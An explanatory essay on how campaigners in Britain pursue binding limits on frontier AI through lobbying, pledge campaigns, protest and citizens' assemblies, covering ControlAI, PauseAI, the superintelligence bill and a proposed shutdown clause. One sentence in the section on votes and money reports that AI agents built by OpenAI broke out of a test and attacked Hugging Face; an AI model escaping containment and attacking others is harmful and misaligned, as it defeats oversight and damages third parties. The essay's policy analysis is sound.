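# Citizens' assemblies, lobbying and protest as strategies for AI safety

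## Three ways to influence AI policy

People who want stricter legal limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how to get them. Some lobby by briefing lawmakers, drafting bills and collecting public commitments. Some march, often for a halt to development. Others ask the government to call a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lottery to mirror the population hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Most of the direct evidence on AI campaigns comes from Britain in 2025 and 2026. The evidence on assemblies comes largely from climate policy and may not apply to AI.

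### What the campaigners want

The common aim of the three strategies is binding limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Britain currently has none. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes a voluntary arrangement in which the AI Security Institute, a government body, tests new models with the companies' agreement. Nothing guarantees that a company will hand over a model before release, disclose an incident, or act when the institute's assessment is less favourable than its own.

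A binding limit would impose a duty instead of relying on that consent. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists the powers the committee wants a new regulator to have. The regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. The power over training matters because a system can do damage inside a company, or escape from a test, before the company sells it.

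Some campaigners want a pause or a ban, not just regulation. A pause would halt development of the most capable AI systems until developers meet agreed safety conditions. A ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, would last for the foreseeable future. LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues for a ban on the ground that even the developers do not know how to control a system smarter than they are. It proposes the AI Security Institute as the enforcer, whereas the Commons committee wants a separate regulator. Companies may be less open with the institute's testers if it can also punish them.

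A ban needs a definition of what it bans, and no agreed definition exists. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes a definition from a bill now before Parliament, which covers any AI system able to seriously damage national security by overpowering or bypassing the human authorities in charge. This defines systems by their effect, which avoids the argument over what intelligence is. But inspectors can't wait to observe that effect, so the bill also provides for monitoring "precursors", the resources and inputs that could be used to build such a system.

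British law is also limited because firms in the United States and China, outside the reach of Parliament, build most of the advanced models. Campaigners in Britain therefore tend to present a domestic law as a first step towards an international agreement, which Britain is well placed to broker, according to the LabourList article.

### Theories of change

A theory of change is an account of the steps by which the backers of an activity expect it to produce the result they want. It helps to write the steps out, because each is a separate factual claim and the chain breaks if any one of them is false. For lobbying the chain runs roughly like this:

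1. Campaigners get meetings with lawmakers and officials, explain the danger and propose a remedy.
2. Some of the lawmakers agree in public. An organised effort to collect such commitments or signatures, from politicians, experts or citizens, is a pledge campaign.
3. Each name makes it safer for the next lawmaker to sign, and ministers learn that a bill would find votes.
4. The government introduces a bill and Parliament passes it.

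British lobbyists have taken some of the steps on this list. ControlAI, a non-profit, drafted the superintelligence bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. It is a private member's bill, meaning it comes from an individual MP rather than the government. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that such bills rarely become law. MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue and put pressure on ministers, so this one fits step 3 better than step 4.

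Protest works on politicians from the other direction, through the people who elect them:

1. People turn out, in large numbers or in a way that disrupts something.
2. Journalists cover the protest, and people who had never thought about the issue hear the demand.
3. Voters who share the worry begin to judge politicians by it.
4. Politicians conclude that doing nothing will cost them more than acting.

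A protest slogan can demand a pause in AI development, but it is too short to specify the level of capability at which the pause begins or the conditions on which it ends. Somebody else has to write those details into the law.

The chain for a citizens' assembly is longer at the start:

1. A convener, usually a government, a parliament or a local council, calls the assembly, sets its question and undertakes to receive its recommendations.
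2. A lottery picks the members.
3. The members hear evidence, discuss it and vote on recommendations.
4. The convener publishes a response that accepts or rejects each recommendation.
5. The convener acts on the ones it has accepted.

Campaigners hope ministers will find the recommendations hard to dismiss, because they come from ordinary people who have studied the question and want nothing from the government in return. But step 1 requires a decision from the people the campaigners are trying to influence. Pull the Plug, a British group that asks for a citizens' assembly on AI, must first persuade someone in power to call one, and can only do that through lobbying and protest. A charity or university can convene its own assembly, but ministers don't have to respond to it.

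### Insiders and outsiders

An insider strategy uses private access to lawmakers and officials to influence policy through briefings, drafting and advice, while an outsider strategy uses public pressure through marches, disruption and media attention.

Companies usually have more inside access than safety campaigners do. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the United States Senate, organised nine "AI Insight Forums" at which technology executives spoke to senators without press or public present. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that this secrecy is partly why the AI bills of those years failed, because few people outside the room understood the proposals or saw a need for them. That is plausible, but Hickok and Rotenberg had opposed the forums from the start, and Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from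 the negotiations, which could also explain the failure.

One organisation can both protest and lobby. PauseAI organises protests, but it also briefs MPs, one of whom cited its briefing and thanked its staff for their help in a Commons debate on 10 December 2025 (reproduced by Westminster Brief). The two kinds of work may help or hinder each other. When the actions of radical campaigners raise or lower support for more moderate ones in the same cause, the change is called the radical flank effect.

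### How a citizens' assembly works

The organisers of a citizens' assembly first send invitation letters to thousands of addresses drawn at random. Most people ignore them. Those who volunteer give their age, sex, region and similar details, and the organisers then hold a second lottery among them, with quotas based on those details. In a country where a fifth of adults are over 65, an assembly of 100 keeps about 20 seats for that age group, and chance decides who gets them. Selection by lottery, usually with adjustments of this sort, is called sortition. For example, six Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK in June 2019. Its organisers sent letters to 30,000 households that November, and the 108-member assembly met in 2020.

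The second lottery corrects only for what the organisers measure. Someone who gives up several weekends to talk about AI is probably more curious or worried about it than a neighbour of the same age who ignored the invitation. Organisers can reduce this bias but not eliminate it. They can pay members and cover their travel, which brings in people who could not otherwise afford to come, and they can add a quota for opinions, as Climate Assembly UK did for concern about climate change.

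The members then meet over several days, often spread across weeks or months. They first hear short talks from experts and advocates with different views, and ask them questions. Then they work in small groups, each with a facilitator who explains the task and stops the most confident speakers from taking over. The groups draft, compare and revise recommendations, and at the end everyone votes, usually in secret. A good final report gives the votes for each recommendation, so that readers can tell near-unanimity from a narrow majority. Whoever picks the question and the speakers has a lot of influence over the result, so organisers often appoint an advisory panel from several sides of the dispute to check the programme. That panel would have a hard job on AI, because experts disagree about whether the gravest risks are real.

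Unlike a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery, a people's assembly is an open meeting that anyone may attend, so its attendees can't be assumed to represent the population. A minister can learn from a full hall that many people care about the subject, but not what the rest of the country would think.

Opinion polls try to mirror the population, but the people who answer them have usually heard no evidence and have a few seconds for each question. In September 2025, City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reported YouGov polling in which nearly four in five Britons supported the creation of an AI regulator, while 95 per cent wanted a power to shut down unsafe AI. If the same sample answered both questions, at least 15 per cent wanted the power but did not support creating a regulator, the obvious body to hold it. Members of an assembly would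 have time to notice such a mismatch in their views and decide what they meant.

The last distinction is between advisory and binding assemblies. An advisory assembly only makes recommendations, whereas the government has promised, or is required by law, to carry out the decisions of a binding one. In Britain, a promise is more likely than a legal requirement. Such a promise is weaker than the word "binding" suggests, because even a minister who intends to keep it needs a majority in Parliament to pass any new law, and an assembly cannot force MPs to vote for one.

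### The political position in December 2026

The British government has not introduced a bill on frontier AI or given a date for one. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that build the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's legislative plans, repeated the idea in softer words. Some 20 months later, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) complained that there had been neither a bill nor a consultation. Two parliamentary committees have since called for legislation. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, chiefly because of harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination and sexualised deepfakes. Sobel chairs that committee too, and in its press release, *Wide-ranging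 AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), he asked for a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement". On 18 November the Commons business committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which identifies ten gaps in the country's safeguards and asks for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said in October that "We will legislate wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers in his announcement, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. On 30 November Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, warned that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" as AI moves towards systems that could build themselves without human control. The Prime Minister's Office's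 *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announces a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The only bill it promises to pass is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens the rules for essential services and their suppliers but does not regulate the development of frontier models. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) cites the journalist Tom Ough, who attributes Burnham's change of mind mainly to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the government's own AI Security Institute. This is one commentator's reading, but it gives no credit to campaigners.

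In the United States the main federal commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the chiefs of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump has little interest in further measures. Earlier that month he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports. Some members of Congress want legislation. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes a September letter in which ten representatives from both parties asked for an immediate start on AI oversight bills, just before the House went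 into recess until after the midterm elections. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence. The midterms gave the Democrats a Senate majority from January 2027, and the party is still debating who should lead it. Hickok and Rotenberg cite an NBC News exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two, and 76 per cent of voters opposed a new data centre in their own community, so an unknown share of that 56 per cent may have been thinking of local construction rather than systems beyond human control. Any bill the new Senate passes will also need the approval of the House and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

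## The case for lobbying and pledge campaigns

Lobbyists for limits on AI believe that lawmakers have done little about superintelligence mainly because nobody has explained it to them. "Most lawmakers have never heard about superintelligent AI or its risks", according to *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of ControlAI, the non-profit that drafted the British bill. If so, campaigners can explain it to them in person, which requires only some preparation and a train fare for each meeting. The House of Commons has 650 members, their addresses are public, and meeting people who have requests is part of their job. Lobbyists can talk directly to the people who will vote on the law, whereas protesters have to reach millions of voters and hope that those voters' concern reaches Parliament.

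ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, has a further reason for explaining the danger in full instead of just asking for a vote. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Andrea (2026) argues that a treaty against superintelligence would require money, diplomatic leverage and years of attention from governments, and that only leaders who believe in the danger will keep committing them. He wants a coalition of countries that takes superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war and enforces a ban through inspections and sanctions, and he sees Britain as the proof of concept.

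### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI calls its method the Direct Institutional Plan. Its staff draft the policy they want, approach everyone involved in making law, and ask each of them to take a public position. The plan also covers officials, journalists and civil society, but most of the visible work in Britain has been with members of Parliament and of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

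The policy text gives staff something to offer politicians they have convinced in a meeting. A backbench MP has a small office and no government lawyers, so a finished bill saves a lot of work. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped write ControlAI's bill, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). ControlAI has also presented a full draft bill to the prime minister's office, according to its *Campaign Statement*.

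The next stage is cold contact, which means writing to politicians who have never heard of the sender. lgonza and a co-author, both of the allied group Torchbearer Community, describe this stage in a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for debating how to do the most good. ControlAI began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts and about three staff to brief British politicians. It also gave the public a tool for writing to their representatives. British subscribers to its mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or one for every thousand emails at best.

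Briefings work much better. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes the first months of briefings by a policy adviser at ControlAI, who usually went with a colleague. Just over a third of the politicians she met were MPs, a similar share were peers, and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures. She held eight more meetings with only parliamentary staff. ControlAI's briefers talk openly about human extinction, although deepfakes or job losses would be easier subjects for a first meeting. A politician who signs up because of deepfakes has no particular reason to support a ban on superintelligence later.

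At the end of the briefing, the staff ask the politician to sign a statement, and ControlAI publishes the names. The plan depends on publication because it lets an MP who fears looking foolish see that a former defence secretary and a former AI minister have already signed. Some politicians go on to make the argument themselves. *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, a February 2026 article by the Labour peer Hunt, calls on Britain to lead a pause in developing the most advanced models and cites ControlAI as part of the coalition demanding a ban.

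Supporters can also raise the subject in Parliament, where a minister has to answer on the record. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In the debate of 8 January, one peer urged the government to acknowledge publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, to prevent its development in Britain and to champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Written questions use the same tactic on a smaller scale. In reply to one from December 2025, the minister Kanishka Narayan said that superintelligence was uncertain but that the government must take the possibility seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

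The last step is legislation, which needs a sponsor. Alex Sobel, who introduced ControlAI's bill, came from the group's list of supporters.

### ControlAI's results

Almost all the figures on this campaign come from ControlAI or its allies. García Martínez had briefed over 70 British parliamentarians by mid-May 2025, and later reported twice as many meetings in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The campaign had over 100 parliamentary supporters by December 2025, when City AM covered it in *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across all the countries where it works, and on 5 May it had 125 British signatories from more than 160 meetings. The newest totals, published on its website in August, are more than 400 lawmakers briefed in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, with over 125 British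 supporters and over 30 Canadian ones.

Anyone can check the signatories' names, but outsiders have to rely on ControlAI for the number of briefings and what happened in them. The group puts its success rate at about one in two. lgonza gives a more exact figure of 48.5 per cent, which excludes politicians who already supported the cause and those who signed without a meeting. That is a high rate for such an unfamiliar subject. But politicians who accept an invitation to discuss human extinction are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore it, so ControlAI can't expect to persuade half of the people it has not yet met.

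Recruitment also seems to have slowed. The first hundred supporters took about a year, or about eight a month, and the next 25 took five months, or five a month. In late July Fortune (2026) still gave the total as "more than 125", as did ControlAI's own site in August, though that rounded figure may hide some growth. If recruitment did slow, the staff may have turned to the bill by then, or the easiest recruits may have already signed.

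Of the 125 signatories in May, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. About 46 were therefore MPs, or 7 per cent of the Commons. The other 32 belonged to devolved legislatures and cannot vote on Westminster bills.

Early results suggest that cold contact can get meetings abroad too. In Canada a single employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and Miotti and other campaigners testified at parliamentary committee hearings. In the United States the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period.

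### How ControlAI compares with eight other campaigns

lgonza's post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatures in 16 months is a lot. The co-authors chose campaigns that varied in method, size and political setting, and all eight are well known and relatively successful. Two recruited few or no parliamentarians. Greenpeace instead collected pledges from 223,737 voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months. The rates below are the other campaigns' totals divided by time and by parliamentary staff.

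| Campaign | What politicians did | Total | Per year | Per year for each full-time parliamentary advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on superintelligence | 125 in 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 in about 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 in about 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 in 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |
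| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters against net zero policies | About 50 in about 3 years | 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a network of Conservative MPs | 130 at its peak, after 15 years | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK | Joined all-party groups on its issues | 375 in 40 years | 9 | 1–2 |

ControlAI does well on both measures but doesn't clearly come first on either. The Big Ask recruited more politicians per year, and Zero Hour's range per advocate extends above ControlAI's figure. The ranges are wide because the staff numbers are estimates. The calculation also counts only parliamentary advocates, leaving out six to twelve other employees at ControlAI and more than 75,000 registered supporters at Zero Hour.

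ControlAI had a harder cause to promote than Zero Hour. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. Zero Hour launched after Parliament had already adopted a net zero target and declared a climate emergency.

The paper concludes that ControlAI is among the most cost-effective causes for donors who worry about extinction, which goes well beyond what its comparison can support. It discloses that some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community and that ControlAI commented on a draft. The eight cases are a hand-picked sample, and the commitments differ so much that their totals are hard to compare. ControlAI's rate also covers only its first 16 months, when the most sympathetic politicians were still available, whereas the rate for Results UK is an average over four decades, during which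 the charity was mostly building relationships rather than collecting names.

Signatures are only a means to a law. The Big Ask got a Climate Change Bill into the Queen's Speech 18 months after its launch, and the bill became law in 2008. The People's Pledge helped bring about the EU referendum. Both campaigns had a lot of public support. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask, and 61 per cent of voters already wanted a referendum when the People's Pledge began. Eighteen months into its campaign, ControlAI had an amendment that the government did not support.

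### The shutdown amendment and the superintelligence bill

That amendment was ControlAI's first attempt to turn its support into law. On 18 March 2026 Sobel proposed adding a "kill switch" to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru supported him. His clause would let a minister order a data centre or an AI system to be shut down in an emergency. It defines an emergency as a situation reasonably likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale, seriously weaken national security or cause severe harm to human life.

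Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centre operators would have to prepare for such an order, including by installing shutdown equipment and holding regular emergency exercises. The minister would have to give as much notice as possible, and an operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. The clause also requires a government report on the possible causes of AI emergencies, including superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents this as a chance to define superintelligence in law for the first time. That may matter more to the campaign than the switch itself, which could not shut down models running outside the UK.

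Attaching the clause to a government bill was shrewd, because ministers want the bill to pass and may bargain over its contents. They have not done so yet, and the government rejected the kill switch, as Mondaq reports. Sobel urged the House of Lords, in an article for PoliticsHome, to take up the idea in the autumn. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer on ControlAI's list of supporters, did so in September, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The Lords can add a clause against the government's wishes, but the government can then use its Commons majority to remove it.

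The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is more ambitious. It would ban superintelligence in Britain, restrict its precursors and commit the country to seeking an international ban. Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make the case for a new law in a short speech. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned a small Westminster audience, including some MPs, the day before of a serious chance of a "Chernobyl-sized" AI disaster.

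Three days later ControlAI published a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers asking Burnham to support the bill. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach, but it left some room for negotiation. Ministers were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

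The bill has almost no chance of becoming law in this form, mainly because Parliament gives private members' bills little time, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains. The Commons debates them on a few Fridays a year, and bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule wait behind others. If the House runs out of time before it reaches one, a single MP can block it by calling "Object". The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on Friday 13 November. Mondaq describes Sobel's bill as the latest in a series of private members' bills on AI.

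The bill puts pressure on ministers and also gives others a text to copy. ControlAI also advised on the American counterpart, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in late September. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House version, which combines a ban on superintelligence with a pause. Developers could not train or modify any system above a computing threshold (10²⁵ operations, adjusted annually) until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. Both versions were still in committee in November and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

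### What each kind of pledge costs the signer

A signature is informative only if an insincere person would have hesitated to sign. Pledge campaigns on AI have used three forms of commitment, which place very different burdens on signatories.

A politician who signs ControlAI's statement appears by name and face on a public list and may have to defend the decision to colleagues, voters and party managers. The wording makes signing easier to defend. The sentence about extinction only reports what Nobel laureates, scientists and company chiefs have said. The signer does personally endorse the claim that superintelligence would endanger national and global security, but the remedy is for Britain to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", with no mention of a ban. That promise comes from Labour's manifesto, so a Labour MP can sign without opposing party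 policy.

Signing the September letter carried more political risk. The government had already refused to back the bill, so any Labour MP who signed was publicly asking the prime minister to change his mind. The letter is therefore a better measure of committed support than the list of 125. Some of the 93 Westminster supporters of the earlier statement may not have been willing to go that far, while others may have been on holiday or never seen the letter. Peers and former ministers also risk less than an MP who hopes for promotion, since peers never face an election and most former ministers have already had their careers. PauseAI has collected politicians' signatures for a letter of its own.

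Mass and expert statements require much less of most people. The best known is the superintelligence statement, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. A member of the public can sign in a minute and do nothing more. The statement's value comes from its prominent signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped to invent the technology, so their signatures show that the worry isn't just ignorance. The Independent's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* notes that the organisers also recruited the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to appeal to supporters of Donald Trump. Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security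 adviser, also signed.

A short text attracts such a wide range of signatories partly because they can interpret it differently. Russell signed and wrote that the proposal merely required adequate safety measures and was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The signatures therefore show lawmakers that many eminent people are worried, but not which law they would accept. "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, is the same kind of statement.

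In a conditional pledge, people promise to act only if enough others make the same promise. Readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for an international halt, can pledge in this way to join a march. Suppose 50,000 people would travel to a march of 50,000, but none of them wants to join a march of 200. Without a way to coordinate, they all stay at home, and politicians conclude that nobody cares. With a conditional pledge, nobody has to travel until the organisers know that the crowd will be large.

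People who sign the pledge don't have to do anything until the total reaches the threshold, so before then it's only slightly more informative than a petition. After that they have to give up a day or two and buy a train or plane ticket, and the turnout shows how many of them meant it. Setting the threshold too high is also risky, because a public counter stuck far below its target makes the campaign look weak. The same kind of pledge might suit MPs who would vote for a ban if they were sure others would too, although ControlAI's statement has no such condition.

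### Votes, money and closed doors

Critics can fairly object that an MP's signature doesn't guarantee a vote. A Commons majority takes about 320 MPs, and ControlAI had the support of around 46 in May. Only 11 signed the shutdown amendment, which was a legislative proposal rather than a statement of concern. The list of supporters also doesn't show whether an MP would defy party managers' instructions to vote the other way.

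Lobbyists reply that a small group can put a subject on the agenda and events can then make it urgent. In July 2026 agents built by OpenAI broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. By September campaigners had a finished bill, an MP to introduce it and dozens of politicians ready to sign a letter. A campaign that began its briefings after the attack would have had none of these. This is the best argument for lobbying early, but it implies that the briefings alone were not enough.

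It is also hard to tell how much the lobbying contributed to the government's change of tone. In the week that Sobel introduced his bill, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, and his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned with a similar warning. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that MPs then questioned Burnham about the dangers, while the former minister Darren Jones called for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. These politicians were responding at least partly to people inside the industry. When Burnham spoke of a "tipping point" on 30 November, he read to MPs from a letter by the AI Security Institute. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* lists the four areas where he wants international agreement. They include incident reports and independent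 checks on developers, which are close to what many campaigners want, but they do not include a ban on superintelligence.

A second difficulty is that a safety campaign can't hope to match industry's money or access to ministers. lgonza's post counts at least 530 AI-related meetings between industry and ministers from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one for ControlAI. In AI meetings at the science and technology department, industry outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, against 28 for all non-industry organisations. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, though, and the disclosures don't show what anybody said.

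ControlAI responds by lobbying where the companies are less active. Backbench MPs and peers get much less attention than ministers, and the first briefing on a subject probably changes a listener's mind more than later ones do. However, the public registers leave out meetings with ordinary MPs, so companies may be talking to them more than the figures suggest. Backbenchers' support is also easier to win because it matters less. Ministers decide which bills get time in Parliament, so at some point the campaign has to persuade the government itself. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday before his November warning, but he pressed them about the pace of progress, so access did not guarantee the companies a friendly hearing.

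Private meetings may also cause distrust. The main example is the Senate's nine closed-door AI Insight Forums of 2023. Hickok and Rotenberg had asked Schumer that June to hold open hearings and publish the briefing materials. The forums led to a report that emphasised funding for AI and contained little on safeguards, and bills on election deepfakes, high-risk systems and personal data all failed. Hickok and Rotenberg add that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026. These figures measure worry about the technology and don't show that closed meetings caused it. Few Americans have probably heard of the forums.

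Unlike Schumer's meetings, ControlAI's are supposed to lead to a public result. Voters can read the statement, the draft bill and the names of the politicians who support them, and can ask their own MP for an explanation. But they can't see what the staff said in the meetings, how they answered doubts, or which politicians listened and declined to sign. ControlAI could reduce the suspicion by publishing its standard briefing and a log of its meetings, which would also let outsiders check its success rate.

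## The case for protest and a mass movement

Organisers of AI protests agree with ControlAI that a good briefing can convince a politician, but they doubt that a convinced politician will act. PauseAI, the best known of the protest groups, is a federation of volunteer chapters in more than 15 countries that wants a global pause. When it held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but asked for more public support. A politician who acts first on AI comes into conflict with an industry that her government wants to attract. If no voter has written to her about AI, nobody will punish her for ignoring it, so PauseAI wants to mobilise voters who will press her to act.

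### Why a convinced politician may do nothing

Many people worry about AI, but few vote on it. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* claims that most people already want AI development to slow down, and some polls support this. In a British YouGov poll for ControlAI, 60 per cent backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023). Yet in an American survey from about the same time, fewer than one person in 200 named AI as their most important political issue. Staff of an Australian MP told a PauseAI volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although surveys found that about four in five people were concerned about its downsides. The American exit poll of November 2026 suggests that AI now affects more votes, though the poll question also mentioned data centres.

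Each AI company knows roughly what a pause would cost it and can pay people to prevent one. But each voter would get only a tiny share of the benefit of safer AI, so hardly anyone lobbies for it unprompted. Trade unions and environmental groups solve this problem by recruiting members and telling them when to write, call or march, and PauseAI hopes to do the same for AI.

Politicians also fear embarrassment. A politician who warns of human extinction alone will look foolish if she is wrong, but if she joins a large and respectable crowd, she shares the blame. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, used to work in finance and compares politicians to fund managers, whose clients forgive a loss if every other fund has suffered it too. ControlAI eases this fear with its list of signatories, and PauseAI would do so by showing politicians a crowd of their own voters.

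The last part of the argument is about timing. PauseAI borrows the idea of a "moment of the whirlwind" from Mark and Paul Engler's book *This Is an Uprising* (2016), in which a shock brings out far more people than the movement's regular members and politicians briefly consider measures they would normally dismiss. Campaigners can use that time only if they already have trained organisers, a way to reach supporters and an agreed demand. Lobbyists make the same case for having a bill ready, but a network of local groups takes years to build, compared with months for drafting a bill.

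PauseAI demands an international treaty because any country that paused alone would expect others to overtake it. A few countries could start the negotiations and others could join later. PauseAI also describes a shortcut through the supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, so any one of the three could stop the whole industry by withholding its products. None of them is British, which leaves the British chapter with the treaty. The chapter argues that Britain has influence because it is home to Google DeepMind and hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023.

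### Ten thousand volunteers or a million marchers

PauseAI UK has sketched two ways in which it might succeed, and says it is working towards both.

One strategy is for PauseAI to become a special-interest group with 10,000 dedicated volunteers. Each MP would have 20 of them in the constituency, although covering all 650 constituencies would take 13,000. The volunteers would email the MP's office and then turn up together for a meeting. Whenever politicians dealt with AI policy, they would receive PauseAI's view by post, email and telephone. The plan is modelled on the American sugar industry, which once kept a politician's telephone ringing for five weeks with calls from people who made its pumps and boxes.

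In spring 2026 the group was far from either number. About 20 volunteers spent more than three hours a month working behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 could be relied on to attend events. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, put the chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated people before AI transforms the world at about 20 per cent with his current staff and 50 per cent with a staff of ten. He counted anyone who gave five hours a month as dedicated. If the number of reliable volunteers doubled every seven months, it would grow from 100 to 10,000 in just under four years.

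This plan is lobbying done by voters instead of professional staff. ControlAI got very few signatures from its mass emails, but politicians find it much harder to ignore 20 constituents in a room than 20 copies of an email.

The other scenario is a mass movement. Protests keep doubling in size and new chapters open in every major city. Then an AI accident kills or harms enough people to frighten the country, but doesn't end civilisation. PauseAI UK immediately announces a march, a million people come to Westminster, and the prime minister has to commit to negotiating a global pause.

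A march of a million people would be large even for London. Organisers estimated that half a million people joined an anti-far-right march there in March 2026 (Henrys, *Half a million gather in London for biggest anti-far right demo*), but the police's first estimate was just over 50,000 (Dnews, *Λονδίνο*). Estimates of a march's size can therefore depend heavily on who counts. A huge march also doesn't oblige a prime minister to change policy. In February 2003, about 750,000 people by the police count marched through London against the invasion of Iraq, and Britain joined the invasion the next month.

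### What PauseAI has achieved

PauseAI UK's results in Parliament have come from volunteer lobbying. In August 2025 it published an open letter, signed by over 60 British politicians, to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The letter accused the company of breaking its safety commitments, and *TIME* reported that DeepMind had not let the AI Security Institute test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to the next major version, Gemini 3 Pro.

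That is the closest PauseAI has come to changing what a company does, but the cause is uncertain. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* describes a protest the group had also led against Google DeepMind over the same model, and Google may have been reacting to the press or to the institute itself. The signatures did come from contacting politicians.

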